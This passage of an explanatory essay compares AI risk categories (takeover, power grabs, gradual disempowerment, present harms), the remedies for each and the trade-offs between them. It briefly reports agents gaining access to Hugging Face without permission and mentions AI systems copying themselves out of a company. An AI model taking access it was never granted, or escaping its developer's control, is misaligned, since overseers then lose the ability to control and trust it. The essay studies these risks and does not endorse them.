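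Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that this list makes a takeover look like one problem among five. If such a country could take over, so could whoever controlled it, which means the risk of someone seizing power depends on the same ability. If the country joined the economy peacefully, it would soon own a growing share of everything, and Mowshowitz would worry more about rich AIs than rich humans. He also expects the country to improve itself so fast that asking how society would cope over several years is mostly the wrong question.

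The reply is persuasive about systems as capable as the ones Amodei describes, but it applies less well to weaker ones. A president might be able to replace a reluctant civil service with software that follows orders long before any software could conquer the world. In that case, people would lose their influence before loss of control became the main danger.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that separate harms from AI could worsen one another until together they cause an existential catastrophe. Bales sets the takeover aside, assuming that many people and institutions still share power, that change is slow enough for them to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals.

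If Bales is right about the interactions, separate estimates of each risk will be too low. Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of damage on its own, and so would a disinformation campaign. If people no longer believe official advice when the hospitals fail, the two together might do 50. A ranking based on the separate scores would miss 30 of those units and give no way to assign them to one risk or the other.

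Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He wants people to take power concentration and systemic disempowerment seriously alongside a takeover, but doesn't ask them to put either one first. If disempowerment could happen after people had solved the other two problems, it needs work of its own, but that work isn't necessarily more urgent. Tom Davidson, who criticizes the slow argument, thinks much of this work can wait.

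The stronger case for putting disempowerment first is that it is neglected, though this case concerns sudden seizures of power more than slow decline. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. It said working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover because so few people did. It also acknowledged that the problem might turn out to be less pressing than it looked, or mostly disappear if people dealt with the other problems.

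The top problem on 80,000 Hours' current list is still misaligned AI that gains power, followed by power grabs and then catastrophic pandemics. Gradual disempowerment is among the "emerging" problems, which 80,000 Hours considers more speculative. Cyberattacks have no entry in the main ranking, although they are prominent in the British and American mandates. This may be because they are less neglected, since banks and other companies already pay for protection against hackers to avoid losing money.

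### Present harms, and the view that AI is normal

Other critics think the debate focuses on risks too far in the future. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI and security, told ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies. Other analysts in the same article thought a catastrophe was likely if the industry failed to adopt adequate safeguards.

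Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the sceptical case. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of important decisions. If so, they argue, the most important risks are discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. People and organisations would cause these by using AI to pursue their own interests.

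Several of these harms also appear in accounts of disempowerment, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect them to end in an existential catastrophe. They compare the harms to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. Those did enormous damage, and societies eventually responded, partly through new political movements. A defender of the disempowerment argument would answer that factory owners still needed workers, who could therefore go on strike.

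They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true danger might be zero and further research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today would show that it can't happen.

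They doubt this mainly because organisations give a machine important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

The incidents of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it, and Anthropic released the more usable version of Mythos 5 although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, the companies did find the faults and begin to correct them. The risk may still be speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but researchers now have misbehaviour to study, and the first results don't suggest that the risk is zero.

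Official mandates have moved away from some present harms. When the British government renamed its AI institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Fraud and child sexual abuse stayed in the institute's remit, so the government kept the present harms that are crimes.

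### Where the staff and money go

Few reliable figures divide spending by category. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it is helping to distribute over £15 million in research grants. It doesn't break these figures down by risk. Some of its work couldn't be divided, since a team that studies how to get a model's full performance in a test helps with both misuse and loss of control.

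Estimates of staff are rougher but more informative. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while many other AI risks have tens. The organisation's main list describes AI-enabled power grabs as a new field with only a handful of people. The same page puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, including those in which AI plays no part.

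These estimates come from an organisation that wants people to enter these fields, and a head count in one field can't be compared with a budget in another. But the gap between 1,000 people and a few dozen is large enough that even sizeable errors would not close it. Given the earlier reasoning about doubling, this gap is a reason to favour work on power concentration unless that work is much less tractable, which may well be the case for researchers who have no influence over how companies and governments buy AI.

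### When one remedy makes another risk worse

Governments could reduce misuse by limiting who can build or use powerful AI, for example by restricting chip exports, requiring licences for developers or banning open-weight models. They might also find it easier to prevent loss of control with only a few developers to watch. But those developers, and the governments that supervise them, would then have abilities that nobody else could match.

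Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depended on the same model, one flaw would affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If thieves then stole the model, defenders who had relied on keeping it secret would have little else to protect them. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that governments that fail to strengthen society's defences may later have to impose harsher, less effective restrictions.

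How much a restriction concentrates power depends on what it restricts. A filter that stops the public from getting help with dangerous viruses gives the company very little political power, because such help is of little use in governing a country. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that exclusive use of a model better than any human at hacking, planning and persuasion could enable a coup. Governments could therefore support narrow limits on biology without accepting the same argument for restricting general abilities.

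Releasing a model's weights openly lets small companies, poorer countries and independent researchers use and study the model without anyone's permission. But criminals can use it too, and nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Open release also spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because anyone can download the weights but only a few organisations have the computers to run a million copies.

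OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer, yet the company offered the advanced cyber functions of its Astra model to a small group first. These positions are compatible if the restriction is temporary and most people soon get something nearly as good, but not if the gap between the public and private models keeps growing.

Amodei describes a longer chain of conflicts. Building AI slowly and carefully could let authoritarian states get ahead, but a democracy that builds AI tools to resist them could turn those tools on its own citizens. Fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Amodei proposes denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries, which would give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. This might reduce the danger from abroad, but it wouldn't prevent a power grab at home, and it depends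 on democracies spending the extra time on safety.

In the same essay, he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By September, ABC News was reporting several industry statements that called for a slowdown, including one from Amodei.

An agreement to slow down could also concentrate power. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. Enforcing those rules would require someone with the power to inspect and halt training anywhere. If the existing companies ran the scheme, they could use it to keep out competitors. Altman and Brockman partly recognise this problem, since they also say competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

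### Measures that serve several categories

Some measures help in more than one category. The entries in this table are judgements based on the mechanisms described above, because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helps | Helps | Stops thieves, but not the owner | Little effect |
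| Strengthening hospitals, power grids and software | Helps | Helps | Helps against hacking | Little effect |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Limiting access to the strongest general models | Helps | Probably helps | Makes it worse | May make it worse |
| Releasing weights openly | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | Probably helps | Unclear |
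| Agreed limits on capability | Helps | Helps | Depends on who enforces them | Gives people more time |

Protecting model weights from theft is unusually valuable because many of the worst scenarios involve stolen models. It keeps a model from criminals, makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself outside the company, and removes one reason Christiano gives for why companies can't slow down. It doesn't stop a chief executive from misusing the company's own model, so whistleblowers and outside audits matter too. An audit that checks a model for secret loyalty to one person could also find goals that nobody intended it to have.

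Stronger defences outside the AI companies work against both human attackers and misaligned systems. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one, so they would rely more on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The same filters would catch fraudulent messages from an AI agent acting on its own. But such defences take time and money to install, and Project Glasswing showed that AI can find flaws much faster than volunteers repair them, so they are a poor reason to drop the safeguards on the models.

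Narayanan and Kapoor call several of these policies "no regret" because they would help whether AI turns out to be normal or superintelligent. Their list includes early-warning systems, transparency rules, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Britain's AI Security Institute is also funding work of this kind. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the institute describes research into remedies for both misuse and loss of control, and warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of keeping them safe.

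These measures help least against gradual disempowerment. Protecting a power grid from hackers, for example, would not keep a country dependent on its citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, which would come closer to addressing the problem, as would a tax system that gives people a lasting right to the income from AI. The companies that test models and the institutes that check their work cannot provide these things. Legislatures and voters would have to do so while votes still carry weight.
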